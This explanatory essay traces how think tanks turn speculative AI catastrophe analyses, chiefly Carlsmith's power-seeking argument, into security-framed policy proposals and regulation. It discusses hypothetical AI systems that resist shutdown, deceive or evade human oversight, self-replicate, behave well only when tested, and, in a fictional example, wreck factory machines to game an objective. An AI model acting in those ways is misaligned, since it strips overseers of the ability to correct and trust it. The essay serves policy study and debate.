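# How think tanks turn speculative AI risk analyses into policy proposals

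## The risk analyses and the organisations that carry them to government

Several think tanks in the United States and Britain study whether advanced AI could cause a catastrophe and propose ways for governments to prevent one. A think tank is a research body outside government that writes for policymakers. It may be funded by government contracts, belong to a university or be an independent nonprofit. Four appear repeatedly in the history of AI policy: RAND, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS). Many of their proposals are based on risk analyses, which are reports or papers arguing that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. These analyses reason mainly from premises and only secondarily from observed harm. The most serious risk they consider is existential risk, the risk of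 human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. Translation is the series of steps that turns a risk analysis into a proposal an official can act on.

In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) list four kinds of catastrophe: loss of control, misuse, war between great powers and authoritarian lock-in. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their wishes. Barnett and Scher's definition also includes the outcome, in which AI disempowers humanity and extinction probably follows. Misuse is harm that people do deliberately with the help of an AI system, though Barnett and Scher also count accidents by careless users.

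### Carlsmith's argument

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith 2021) is one of the fullest analyses of the risk of losing control of AI. Joseph Carlsmith was working at the time for Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI risk work that was renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025. He starts from the premise that power helps with almost any goal, so a capable system with faulty objectives might try to gain power and keep people from taking it back. This would differ from a nuclear accident, which also does lasting damage, because radioactive contamination does not try to spread or to defeat the clean-up.

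The argument concerns AI systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power in today's world, such as research, military strategy, engineering or persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans, and they understand the world well enough to represent what gaining power over people would achieve. Carlsmith splits the path from such systems to catastrophe by 2070 into six premises and gives each a probability, assuming all the earlier ones are true.

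| Premise, in plain words | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Building ones that would not seek power in unintended ways is much harder than building ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in ways that together do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
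| The problem grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounds the result to about 5%. In May 2022 he added a note raising his estimate to more than 10%, without giving new figures for the separate premises.

Two of Carlsmith's estimates, both 40%, lower the total most. The first concerns the difficulty of building safe systems. Carlsmith reasons that machine learning selects systems for measurable behaviour and gives developers no direct control over the objectives those systems acquire. But training might remove most visible power-seeking, ordinary tests should expose many faults before release, and a system would need a rather particular set of incentives to fake good behaviour. The second estimate covers the step from great damage to total disempowerment. A trillion dollars of damage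 is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina but still very far from the end of human control, and people might contain and correct worsening failures.

The 65% for feasibility was a 2021 forecast, and Carlsmith invited readers to substitute their own. In 2025, Barnett and Scher wrote that many experts expected AI to exceed human performance at most cognitive tasks within a few years. Raising feasibility to 100% and keeping the other figures gives a total probability of about 8%.

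These totals are all unstable. When Carlsmith used low and high values for the premises, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations were most on his mind. Long chains of premises can also bias the result downwards, because people hesitate to assign any one premise a probability near 100%. He tried a version with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got roughly 5%, but he thought this was a weak check because he was already used to the longer version. He also regarded the product as a lower bound, because power-seeking AI could cause a catastrophe without every premise holding. He noted a possible upward bias too, since the people he talked to most about the subject were heavily selected for worrying about it.

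Other philosophers reject an earlier step in the reasoning. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, grants that power would help an agent reach many different goals, but not that the agent will therefore pursue it. Agents usually care about several things at once; a person may find money useful for nearly everything and still not rob a bank. Catastrophe would further require systems that accept the permanent disempowerment of humanity in pursuit of their goals. Thorstad argues that neither the informal case nor the leading mathematical theorems about power-seeking show that systems would go this far.

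Some of Thorstad's evidence is thin. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, then asked whether it would give every living person tumours to speed up the research. The model refused on sound moral grounds, but a good answer in conversation is weak evidence of how a far more capable system would act. Thorstad concedes that a system bent on disempowering people would be unlikely to announce its plans. The logical gap is a better objection than the experiment, and few officials have the time or training to settle it.

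Even a faithful summary changes the argument slightly. Thorstad gives each premise a one- or two-word label and treats it as a free-standing claim, but in Carlsmith's argument each premise depends on those before it. This matters because the percentages multiply to 5% only if each one assumes all the earlier steps. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023) matches the premises to a set of simpler claims and warns that the two are not identical.

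### What an official can use

Carlsmith's paper makes no recommendations. He doesn't discuss which interventions are available, and he closes by calling what to do now "a further question". He does consider the role of government, citing regulation, liability and product recalls among his reasons for not setting the probabilities higher. If a rule halved the chance of trillion-dollar failures and changed nothing else, his overall probability would also halve, to about 2.6%. But Carlsmith doesn't link any particular rule to any of his numbers, so a think tank that wants to use his argument has to make that link itself.

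An official needs a problem within the office's remit, a legal power to deal with it, a specific action to take, some idea of the cost and a trigger that shows when the duty begins. Think tanks usually make their case in a policy memo, a short document that sets out a problem and the specific action they want a named decision-maker to take. According to GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), decision-makers lack basic information about what current AI systems can do, a full picture of the policy options and their trade-offs, and above all expert staff. An argument about the year 2070 does not directly fill any of these gaps.

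Think tanks often start from an agency's remit, because the government has already chosen the question. In early 2025 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy asked the public for comments on a planned AI Action Plan. IAPS's *Response to OSTP RFI on AI Action Plan* (2025) is a letter to a named official, headed with the docket number. It offers advice on building trust in American AI, denying advantages to adversaries and preparing to adapt as the technology changes. Those aims suit an office drafting a national AI plan, whether or not its staff expect superhuman AI.

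Legal power can come from a statute or from an executive order, a written directive from the US president to federal agencies under powers granted by the Constitution or a statute. Because an order needs no vote in Congress, a president can issue or cancel one quickly. President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on AI on 30 October 2023, and President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025.

The trigger must be something both a company and a regulator can check. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model among the most capable of its time, but that definition is too vague for a developer to know whether a rule applies. Many proposals therefore base the trigger on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, which a developer can estimate before training begins. A compute threshold is an amount of training compute, or of computing capacity, above which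 a legal duty applies.

Weighing costs against benefits requires a different sort of estimate from Carlsmith's. GovAI's annual report summarises one by its researcher Luca Righetti on bioterrorism. He estimates that if AI raised by ten percentage points the share of science and engineering graduates able to synthesise a pathogen as complex as influenza, and also helped them plan an attack, the annual chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might rise from 0.15% to 1.0%. That is equivalent to 12,000 additional expected deaths a year, or about $100 billion. Six subject experts and five skilled forecasters reviewed the work and reached similar middle estimates, with wide uncertainty. The premises are also speculative, but governments already use deaths per year and dollars to weigh safety rules, so they can compare the estimate with what a rule would cost.

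### Four organisations

RAND is the oldest and by far the largest of the four. It began in 1946 as a US Army Air Forces project and became an independent nonprofit in 1948. It is based in Santa Monica, California, and has four offices in the United States, three in Europe and one in Australia, as well as its own graduate school. In 2024 it had about 2,000 staff and revenue of $514 million, according to doc.surf's *RAND Corporation*, a copy of the Wikipedia entry. Its products include commissioned studies, public reports, congressional testimony and classified research, and its main audience is the agencies and other clients that sponsor the work. Jason Matheny has been president since July 2022. Before that, he led White House policy on technology and national security and was CSET's founding director, according to the *Jason Matheny Biography* (2023) published by the US Congress. RAND's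 work on AI risk belongs to its Global and Emerging Risks division. When RAND (2026) named Matan Chorev the division's director, it said the division covers challenges to "civilization and global security".

CSET opened in 2019 as part of Georgetown University's Walsh School of Foreign Service in Washington. It studies the security implications of emerging technology in general, so its work covers Chinese military procurement, biotechnology, cybersecurity and the technical workforce as well as catastrophic AI risk. CSET's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) describes published studies, public data tools, testimony and briefings for congressional staff, military leaders and allied governments. One of the 2025 studies examined nearly 3,000 Chinese defence contract awards related to AI. CSET also held a closed workshop that year on the automation of AI research, a topic much closer to Carlsmith's concerns.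 Helen Toner, who helped found the centre, became interim executive director in September 2025, and CSET's *Our Team* now lists her as executive director. The page lists about 50 people, excluding affiliates and non-resident fellows.

GovAI began much closer to the risk analyses, inside Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Allan Dafoe founded it there in 2018, building on smaller research groups at Yale and Oxford, and it became an independent nonprofit in 2021. It concentrates on threats that general-purpose AI systems may pose to security, including "the more extreme risks they could pose in the future". It publishes academic papers, policy reports and expert surveys for governments and AI companies. Its other main work is training, and 74 people took part in its three-month fellowships in London and Washington in 2025. Ben Garfinkel is executive director, and GovAI's *Team* page lists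 about 60 people, excluding affiliates and the board. The parent body is a US charity with a British subsidiary.

IAPS, the youngest of these organisations, was launched by Rethink Priorities, a California research nonprofit, in 2023, according to the directory Failure First's *The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS)*. It has no separate charitable status. Rethink Priorities is its fiscal sponsor, runs its operations and is accountable for it through its own board. Staff work mostly remotely, with an office in Washington. Rethink Priorities' *Introducing the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy* gave the mission as reducing risks from frontier AI. On its home page, *Securing a Positive Future in a World With Powerful AI*, the institute now promises to help policymakers and industry leaders "protect innovation" while they deal with large risks and opportunities. It mainly produces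 memos, longer reports and briefings. IAPS's *2025 Year in Review* (2025) lists eight major reports, ten new staff and a class of 29 fellows, under executive director Jenny Marron. In 2026 IAPS advertised for a *Policy Director* to help translate its research for policymakers. The advertisement asked for someone to advise researchers on framing and relevance, to know how Congress authorises and funds programmes, and to build relationships in Congress and the agencies.

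Comparable bodies include the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) and Britain's Centre for Long-Term Resilience. MIRI, which published Barnett and Scher's agenda, turned from technical research towards policy in 2023. LawAI has 28 core staff, according to its *Annual Report 2025*.

### What the legal forms allow

RAND runs four federally funded research and development centres, which do long-term research that the US government cannot easily do itself or buy from ordinary contractors. Federal procurement rules give such centres unusual access to government data and plans. In return, the centres must work objectively, disclose their affairs to the sponsoring agency and refrain from using that access to compete with private firms. The arrangement brings RAND close to officials. It also means that research topics are, in RAND's words,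 "largely driven by client and grantmaker requests". Philanthropists fund research on questions too new for a client to commission. RAND's Global and Emerging Risks division is not one of the four centres.

RAND says it does not advocate for specific policies, but it also advertises "sharp recommendations". Both statements can be true if a RAND author may recommend a measure in a report while RAND itself does not campaign for it. The distinction is subtle, and it matters more when the recommendation concerns a decision that officials are about to take.

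A university centre such as CSET does not have to satisfy a client in the same way. CSET can choose its own questions within what its donors will fund. It publishes under Georgetown University's name and, as part of the university, must meet Georgetown's legal obligations. GovAI and IAPS have the most freedom to set their agendas, but they depend on donors and lack the standing contracts that bring RAND into government offices. IAPS takes no money from for-profit organisations, while RAND's sponsors include private companies.

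Despite their different forms, RAND, Georgetown, GovAI and Rethink Priorities face similar limits on lobbying because all are charities under section 501(c)(3) of the US tax code. They may not support or oppose candidates for office, but they may lobby as long as lobbying is not a substantial part of their activities. A charity that wants a clearer limit can choose a sliding cap on lobbying spending, which never exceeds $1 million a year. Federal contractors, including RAND, also may not charge the cost of lobbying Congress to their government contracts.

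A charity can do a lot to shape government policy without lobbying in the legal sense, because the tax code defines lobbying narrowly, as an attempt to influence legislation. Nonpartisan research generally does not count, even when it reaches a firm conclusion about a bill, so long as it sets out the facts fully and fairly and does not directly urge readers to contact legislators. Expert advice that a congressional committee requests in writing does not count either. The definition also excludes trying to persuade the president to sign an order or an agency to write a rule, since orders and rules are not legislation, though a separate disclosure law does cover some contacts with senior executive officials.

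## Recasting existential risk as a security and public safety problem

Charity law gives think tanks ample room to advise officials, but their advice still has to fall within some agency's existing duties. Few agencies have duties towards humanity's long-term future, so the usual first step in turning existential risk analysis into policy is to describe advanced AI as something that worsens threats many agencies already deal with: biological weapons, cyberattacks and foreign military power. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) similarly concluded from its own project on AI and global risk that AI "changes the speed, scale, complexity, and interaction of risks that already exist".

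Missing legal authority only partly explains why existential risk is recast as a security problem. In 2022 Congress passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, which gave the Secretary of Homeland Security a role in assessing global catastrophic risks. RAND's assessment under the act, by Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024), covers incidents that could set back civilisation worldwide or cause human extinction. At least one US department therefore had a statutory reason to consider extinction before most of the AI proposals discussed here appeared.

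### Matheny's testimony of March 2023

A few months later, RAND's president testified before the Senate committee that oversees the department. In *Challenges to U.S. National Security and Competitiveness Posed by AI*, Matheny (2023) warned of "grave security challenges for which we are currently unprepared" and named novel cyber weapons, large-scale disinformation and the design of advanced biological weapons. He said governments would find these threats hard to manage because private companies, often outside national security frameworks, drive the technology and employ most of the experts. He added that AI advances faster than government reforms, and that intelligence agencies cannot reliably tell harmless use from malicious use or trace an attack to its source.

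His written statement takes up less than three pages. The table sets it beside the six steps of Carlsmith's power-seeking argument.

| Step in the power-seeking argument | Closest material in the testimony |
|---|---|
| Highly capable AI that plans and pursues goals becomes feasible | AI stands out for its rate of progress and range of uses |
| There are strong incentives to build it | Companies drive the technology; China wants to lead the world in AI innovation by 2030; China and Russia are pursuing military AI |
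| Systems with safe objectives are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive | Federal buyers should require measures against systems "misbehaving due to accidents or adversaries" |
| Deployed systems seek power and do enormous damage | People use AI to make cyber weapons, disinformation and biological weapons |
| Humanity permanently loses power | No equivalent; the worst harm mentioned is a pathogen far more destructive than natural ones |
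| That loss is an existential catastrophe | No equivalent |

Carlsmith's discussion of incentives carries over to Matheny's testimony better than the rest of his argument, but it serves a different purpose. Carlsmith uses incentives to explain why people would build systems they might not be able to control. In the testimony, China's ambition is itself the danger, because the United States could lose its lead. Carlsmith is worried about what an AI system might do in pursuit of its own objectives, while nearly all of Matheny's examples involve people using AI against other people.

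Only the phrase about accidents covers misaligned goals, and it covers ordinary software faults as well. The proposed remedy, a purchasing rule, applies only to AI that the government buys or develops.

Matheny proposed eight actions, nearly all of which clearly matched the work of a government body. Homeland Security would track AI in its cybersecurity strategy and in exercises that simulate attacks. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) would work on international standards, and the intelligence agencies would collect more information on AI developers in adversary states. He also suggested giving private experts security clearances and part-time federal posts, spending more on biosecurity, and considering a regulatory framework that weighed AI's risks and benefits. He wanted the government to treat high-performance computing hardware as critical infrastructure and consider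 tracking where it goes and what people use it for.

Several of these measures would also help with loss of control. A government that knew where the largest computers were could more easily supervise dangerous training, whoever was doing it. But the stated reason for a measure affects its design. An official looking for theft or diversion to China will check foreign buyers and physical security, and may see little reason to examine a well-guarded American company, even though that company's own model could be the problem if Carlsmith is right.

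Matheny's written statement never mentions extinction. This is weak evidence of what he believes, because witnesses choose material to suit the committee, and his testimony's title was about national security and competitiveness. The emphasis on security is common, however. HSToday, a homeland security trade publication, notes that discussions of AI risk focus less on questions of control than on malicious actors, though problems of control could be at least as dangerous.

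### How loss of control survived as a clause

Loss of control reached US policy in 2023 as a few words attached to a list of weapons threats. A very similar list had appeared that July in *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), a paper from GovAI and its collaborators. The paper described the problem as one of public safety. It defined frontier models as highly capable models that could cause serious physical harm or disrupt key functions of society on a global scale, through misuse or accident, and gave four examples of dangerous capabilities.

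President Biden signed the 2023 order less than four months later. Section 3(k) of *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023) defines a "dual-use foundation model" as one that is trained on broad data, has at least tens of billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and works in many contexts. The model must also perform well, or be easy to modify to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the national economy, or public health or safety. The order lists three examples of such tasks.

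| Threat | GovAI paper, July 2023 | Executive order, October 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | A non-expert can design and synthesise new biological or chemical weapons | Non-experts find it substantially easier to design, make, obtain or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons |
| Disinformation | The model produces and spreads highly persuasive, individually tailored disinformation | Not in the list |
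| Cyberattack | Unprecedented offensive capabilities could cause catastrophic harm | Automated discovery and exploitation of software flaws enables powerful attacks on many targets |
| Loss of control | "Evading human control through means of deception and obfuscation" | "the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation" |

The order's wording on loss of control is almost identical to the GovAI paper's, but the small differences are significant. The order added "oversight" and changed "and" to "or", so either deception or obfuscation was enough. In the GovAI paper the model itself evades people, while the order refers to a model "permitting" the evasion of control, which could also cover a person who uses a model to escape supervision.

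The match is probably too close to be a coincidence, but it doesn't show who put the phrase in the order. The paper had 24 authors, from organisations including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft as well as GovAI, and it thanked 34 other people for comments. Both documents may also have drawn on another text. For example, they share some language about training on "broad data", which Anderljung and colleagues took from an earlier report on foundation models.

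The GovAI paper had already reduced much of the reasoning behind the clause to a footnote, which said that AI able and inclined to deceive its users could be extremely hard to control. The paper described it as uncertain whether models would develop in that direction, but rash to dismiss the possibility. It also warned that its definition of frontier AI was not precise enough for regulation, a problem the order addressed by adding a compute threshold.

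Section 4.2 contained another trace of the original argument. It used the Defense Production Act, a national defence law, to require companies developing these models to report the results of red-team tests, which are structured attempts to find a system's flaws. Until NIST issued guidance on testing, companies had to include the results of any tests they had conducted on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, the use of software to influence real or virtual events, and "the possibility for self-replication or propagation". A model that could copy itself to other computers would be harder to switch off, so the last item is closer to Carlsmith's concern than anything in Matheny's testimony. But the interim rule did not require companies to test for self-replication.

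The order also required the Secretary of Energy to develop tools for testing AI models. At a minimum, the tools had to cover nuclear, biological, chemical, critical infrastructure and energy-security threats. Evasion of human control had become part of the definition of a dangerous model, but it was not on this list, so the department building some of the government's tests had no explicit instruction to look for it.

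### Nuclear power and aviation as models

Analogies also help recast existential risk as a security and public safety problem, because they give officials a working institution to copy. If an AI model resembles a reactor or an airliner, a government can consider licences, inspections and accident investigations like those the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Federal Aviation Administration already use. Comparisons with nuclear technology are especially common in proposals about catastrophic risk. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that drew lessons for AI from nuclear history or governance.

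Hatz was most optimistic about the studies of domestic safety regulation. Some borrowed the principle that a nuclear operator must show that certain risks will stay below a set limit, which would put the burden of proof on AI developers. Others drew on accident reporting from aviation and nuclear power, or on liability rules under which the operator pays for damage up to a limit and must carry insurance. All of these can work without agreement on the probability of extinction.

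International proposals fared worse. Many authors have suggested an AI equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities to check that countries aren't diverting material to weapons. Most analyses that Hatz reviewed also stressed the idea's limits. Inspectors can count and weigh uranium, but software is easy to copy and changes quickly. Private companies dominate AI development, governments disagree about the danger, and the IAEA has had trouble enforcing its own rules. Partly for these reasons, several authors turned to advanced chips, which are somewhat more like uranium because they are physical objects with a concentrated supply chain.

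Hatz's main conclusion is that an analogy can be useful even when the two technologies differ greatly. It can supply concepts, such as deterrence, as well as warnings. For example, the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, the 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy, because it appeared to lock in American dominance. Ambitious proposals for AI are also easier to discuss because governments seriously debated such a radical plan.

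This finding concerns how researchers use the analogy, and the method favours a positive answer. Hatz included only works that engaged closely with a nuclear case and made recommendations about AI, and left out more general discussions of the comparison. The review can't show that officials who think of AI as nuclear technology make better decisions. Reactors and warheads also differ from the AI systems in the power-seeking argument because they have no objectives, so nuclear safety rules deal with accidents and human misuse. An agency that copied those rules would be well prepared for both, but could still have no procedure for a system that behaves well because it has recognised that it is being tested.

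### Research closer to the original question

Some think tank work has continued to address misalignment or extinction. In the CSET brief *AI Accidents*, Arnold and Toner (2021) presented faulty objectives as an accident risk. They distinguished three types of failure: failures of robustness, when unusual inputs make a system malfunction; failures of specification, when a system pursues something subtly different from what its designers wanted; and failures of assurance, when people cannot adequately monitor or control a system while it is running.

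One of their fictional examples shows how much of the existential risk argument can be recast as a security and public safety problem. A chip factory tells its software to minimise unplanned outages on the packaging line. The software destroys six lithography machines, worth more than $100 million each, by overheating them, and the company goes bankrupt. It apparently does this because a line that receives no chips has no unplanned outages. The software follows its instructions but defeats their purpose, which is the basic problem of misalignment. The example leaves out deception and resistance to correction, and the damage is limited to one company.

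Arnold and Toner based their analysis on AI capabilities that already existed or soon would. They recommended sharing information about accidents and near misses, funding safety research, building capacity for standards and testing, and cooperating across borders. CSET has since moved further towards observed harm with *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, which draws on records of hundreds of real incidents to explain how AI causes harm "in practice, rather than in theory". Such evidence is much easier to defend to an official, but it can't include a catastrophe that hasn't happened.

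RAND returned to the subject more directly in March 2025, when its researcher Jim Mitre spoke to the Senate Armed Services Committee's cybersecurity subcommittee about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide variety of cognitive tasks. *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (Mitre, 2025) covers sudden "wonder weapons", shifts in the balance of power, non-experts who gain the ability to make dangerous weapons, AI systems that act independently, and instability caused by a race to build AGI. Under independent action, Mitre named misalignment and loss of control, and described a system whose objectives give it a reason to resist being turned off.

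That is a fair one-sentence version of the power-seeking argument, given to a military subcommittee two years after Matheny had left it out. Matheny's testimony had listed eight actions, though it contained almost nothing on loss of control. Mitre listed no actions and gave agencies nothing specific to do about that risk. He offered the five problems as a way to judge whether the next National Defense Strategy was taking AGI seriously.

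RAND's *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, also published in 2025, examines whether AI could cause human extinction. Michael Vermeer, who proposed the project, described it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* A scientist, an engineer and a mathematician started from the hypothesis that no one could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, then tried to disprove it by examining nuclear war, disease and climate change.

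Nuclear war would probably not cause human extinction, even if AI launched all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads. Disease is a more plausible cause. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough for the species to recover, but a combination of pathogens could probably approach 100% lethality. AI would still have to reach communities that had isolated themselves. Ordinary global warming would leave some places habitable, but a few hundred megatons of much stronger greenhouse gases would make the whole planet uninhabitable.

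The team concluded that to cause human extinction, an AI would need to have that objective, control the necessary physical systems, win human help and hide its actions, and be able to keep going without people. Vermeer thought someone could plausibly build such a system, perhaps unintentionally. He nevertheless rejected shutting down AI development, because people value its benefits and the catastrophe is highly uncertain. Most of his proposals addressed threats that governments already handle: fewer nuclear weapons, limits on the most powerful greenhouse gases and better pandemic surveillance. He also favoured more AI safety research.

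The RAND study examined whether AI could kill everyone and deliberately left out whether it would try. Thorstad's objection is about whether AI would try, so the study neither answers nor supports it. The study also considered only extinction, which is a stricter outcome than Carlsmith's because people could permanently lose power without dying out.

Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* makes a related criticism, arguing that once AI has control over people, extinction requires no special technology. AI could order some people to kill others, as human rulers have done, and could take its time. This is a reasonable reply to the calculations about warheads and pathogens, but it assumes the loss of control, and most of the disagreement is about how that would happen.

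MIRI has kept the original argument about existential risk and proposed a remedy on the same scale. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, cites extinction from misaligned AI among its reasons for halting dangerous advances in AI capabilities while keeping current, safe applications available. As a result, no existing agency could carry out the proposal alone, and governments would have to accept much more of the underlying argument before agreeing to it.

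### Present harms and the security race

Critics worry that a focus on speculative dangers takes attention from people AI is already harming through discrimination, surveillance or exploitative work. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares texts by MIRI, the investor Marc Andreessen and the Distributed AI Research Institute, which concentrates on present harms. It argues that each outlook treats AI's path as largely fixed, which narrows the policies that seem possible, and that warnings of extinction favour centralised control by experts. The paper examines one text per outlook and shows clearly how the outlooks differ, but it doesn't trace any of them to a government decision.

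In the best available test of public attention, Hoes and Gilardi's *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), participants stayed highly concerned about AI's current problems even after reading dramatic warnings about existential risk. The study consisted of three online experiments with over 10,000 participants in the United States and Britain, according to DIZH, a digitalisation programme of Zurich's universities. In the University of Zurich announcement, Hoes said that discussing long-term risks does not automatically make people less alert to present ones.

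The experiments measured what people worry about, but an agency with a small AI staff faces a harder choice, because an hour spent on pathogen tests can't be spent on a discrimination case. The 2023 order shows that a government can at least address both, since the Federal Register text also contains principles on workers, civil rights, consumers and privacy. Recasting existential risk as a security problem may even worsen the competition for resources in some respects. Although money for biosecurity helps against diseases that exist today, discrimination and bad working conditions fit poorly into a national security brief. Matheny mentioned privacy and civil liberties but not discrimination or working conditions.

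Another objection is that talk of security encourages the race that makes AI dangerous. Khlaaf and West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, start from the risk threshold, the level of danger above which someone must act. The engineer Chauncey Starr proposed an upper limit for nuclear power of about one death per 10,000 people a year. He thought experts should measure risks and society's representatives should decide how much to accept. Khlaaf and West, both of the AI Now Institute, accuse AI companies and safety organisations of making that decision themselves. They argue that these groups, by invoking an arms race and speculative existential risks, help to justify military use of AI that would fail established safety standards.

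*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) finds similar language in companies' replies to the White House request on the AI Action Plan, which IAPS also answered. Amazon, for example, wrote that policies favouring "technological dynamism and open markets" best served economic and national security interests. The paper argues that once policymakers equate leadership in AI with national survival, almost any regulation can seem to help an adversary.

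The charge against safety organisations is too broad. Anderljung and colleagues called for risk assessments before deployment, outside scrutiny and possibly licences, all of which would slow a careless developer. The 2023 order used a defence statute to impose duties on companies, so security language can also support regulation. Mitre warned that a race for AGI could cause the conflict it was meant to deter. The charge is stronger as a warning about how other people will use the argument. A think tank that cites competition with China to support tracking chips can't stop a company from citing the same competition to oppose safety testing.

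Hatz describes a formal model of AI races by Stafford and colleagues in which spending on safety can raise the overall risk, because it encourages competitors to deploy immature systems sooner. Closely matched rivals are especially dangerous in this model. A proposal that presents China as nearly level with the United States may therefore add to the pressure it is meant to manage.

### Whether the argument can support the policy

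More basically, Thorstad doesn't think the case for power-seeking AI is strong enough. He writes that concern on the present scale needs "a correspondingly strong argument", and points to the AI risk summit that British prime minister Rishi Sunak convened in 2023 and to SB 1047, an AI safety bill that California's legislature passed in 2024.

Part of his criticism concerns a 2021 theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues. They modelled an agent that moves between states, each with its own reward. Shutdown is a single state that the agent can never leave, while other moves lead to states with several further options. Of all the ways to shuffle the rewards among the states, at least as many favour the larger set of options as favour shutdown, because the larger set has more states where a high reward could fall. Turner and colleagues concluded that agents would generally tend to avoid being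 turned off, and conjectured that they would accumulate resources at others' expense.

Thorstad answers with a thought experiment that replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states where the agent does things like count sheep and can never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the same theorem implies that most ways of assigning rewards favour going there. Either designers could remove the danger by adding a Dreamland, or the number of available options is a poor guide to what a sophisticated agent will do. He also points out that training doesn't assign values at random. Similarly, it isn't just luck that someone who helps an old lady across the street has no desire to rob her, even though many other sets of values would favour robbing her.

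This is a serious objection to treating the theorem as a forecast, though it does not show that power-seeking is unlikely. How much it matters depends on the proposal. It does not affect measures against AI-assisted biological weapons and cyberattacks, because the case for them rests on human motives that nobody disputes. A reasonable suspicion is enough to justify a duty to report tests for self-replication, and the reports could provide some of the evidence that Thorstad finds missing. Justifying an international halt to AI development takes far more than suspicion. Recasting the risk as a security problem thus means that many proposals no longer depend on the weakest part of the original argument, but it also lets officials adopt them without deciding whether that part is true.

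Evidence for some AI risks has grown since 2023. In July 2023, Anderljung and colleagues judged that the models then in use did not yet appear to have capabilities that posed severe risks to public safety. Two years later, Vermeer wrote in Scientific American that developers had observed AI with the capacity for scheming and deception. The AI incidents disclosed in 2026 added to the documented record, so officials could begin with what a system had done, as they would after an industrial accident. Such incidents are evidence mainly about whether developers can control their systems and how much damage a failure can cause. They are much weaker evidence about whether humanity could permanently lose power.

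## Choosing recommendations when the risk cannot be estimated

Experts still disagree widely about the probability of catastrophe, even with the incidents recorded so far. Carlsmith's own range was about 1% to about 40%, while Barnett and Scher treat loss of control as the default outcome if superhuman AI arrives soon. A think tank that waited for experts to agree might never recommend anything, so it needs a way to choose between measures without a settled probability, whether or not its memos explain the choice.

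### Expected loss and regret

The textbook rule is to minimise expected loss. Suppose that a risk is either real or unreal, that p is the probability that it is real, and that L(a, real) and L(a, unreal) are the losses that follow from action a in each case. Then:

Expected loss of a = p × L(a, real) + (1 − p) × L(a, unreal)

An adviser who follows this rule picks the action with the lowest total, and can't do so without a value for p.

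Regret avoids that requirement. It is the extra loss from an action compared with the best action available in the same circumstances:

Regret of a in state s = L(a, s) − the lowest loss that any available action gives in s

The minimax regret rule picks the action whose largest possible regret is smallest. According to *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (2022), which is mainly about infrastructure, planners like such rules because they are cautious and work without probabilities.

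For example, a government could take no action, require AI developers to report tests and incidents, or require them to get a licence for each frontier model.

| Action | Loss if risk is real | Loss if unreal | Regret if real | Regret if unreal | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inaction | 100 | 0 | 70 | 0 | 70 |
| Reporting duty | 70 | 2 | 40 | 2 | 40 |
| Licensing | 30 | 20 | 0 | 20 | 20 |

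The expected losses are 100p for inaction, 2 + 68p for reporting and 20 + 10p for licensing. Inaction and reporting have equal expected losses when 32p = 2, or at a probability of about 6%. Reporting and licensing have equal expected losses when 58p = 18, or at about 31%. Inaction therefore has the lowest expected loss below about 6%, reporting between about 6% and 31%, and licensing above that. Carlsmith's range includes probabilities in all three intervals.

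Licensing is the best choice under the minimax regret rule because its largest regret is only 20. Yet a policy memo would call reporting the low-regret measure, which usually means a policy that has little downside if the feared risk proves unreal. This definition covers only one column of the table. If the risk is real, reporting has a regret of 40, twice the largest regret for licensing.

Regret also depends on which options the author lists. If the author leaves out licensing, the smallest available loss when the risk is real becomes 70. The largest regret from reporting then drops from 40 to 2, even though reporting protects people no better than before.

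One weakness of the minimax rule is that it ignores probability, so it would select licensing even if the chance of a real risk were one in a million. It is also sensitive to the estimated losses. If the loss from licensing in a world without the danger were 41 instead of 20, the rule would select reporting. But it does not inherently favour modest policies. In climate economics, *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) built 100 model structures from published research and ranked policies by their maximum regret. As its title indicates, robustness favoured faster emissions cuts.

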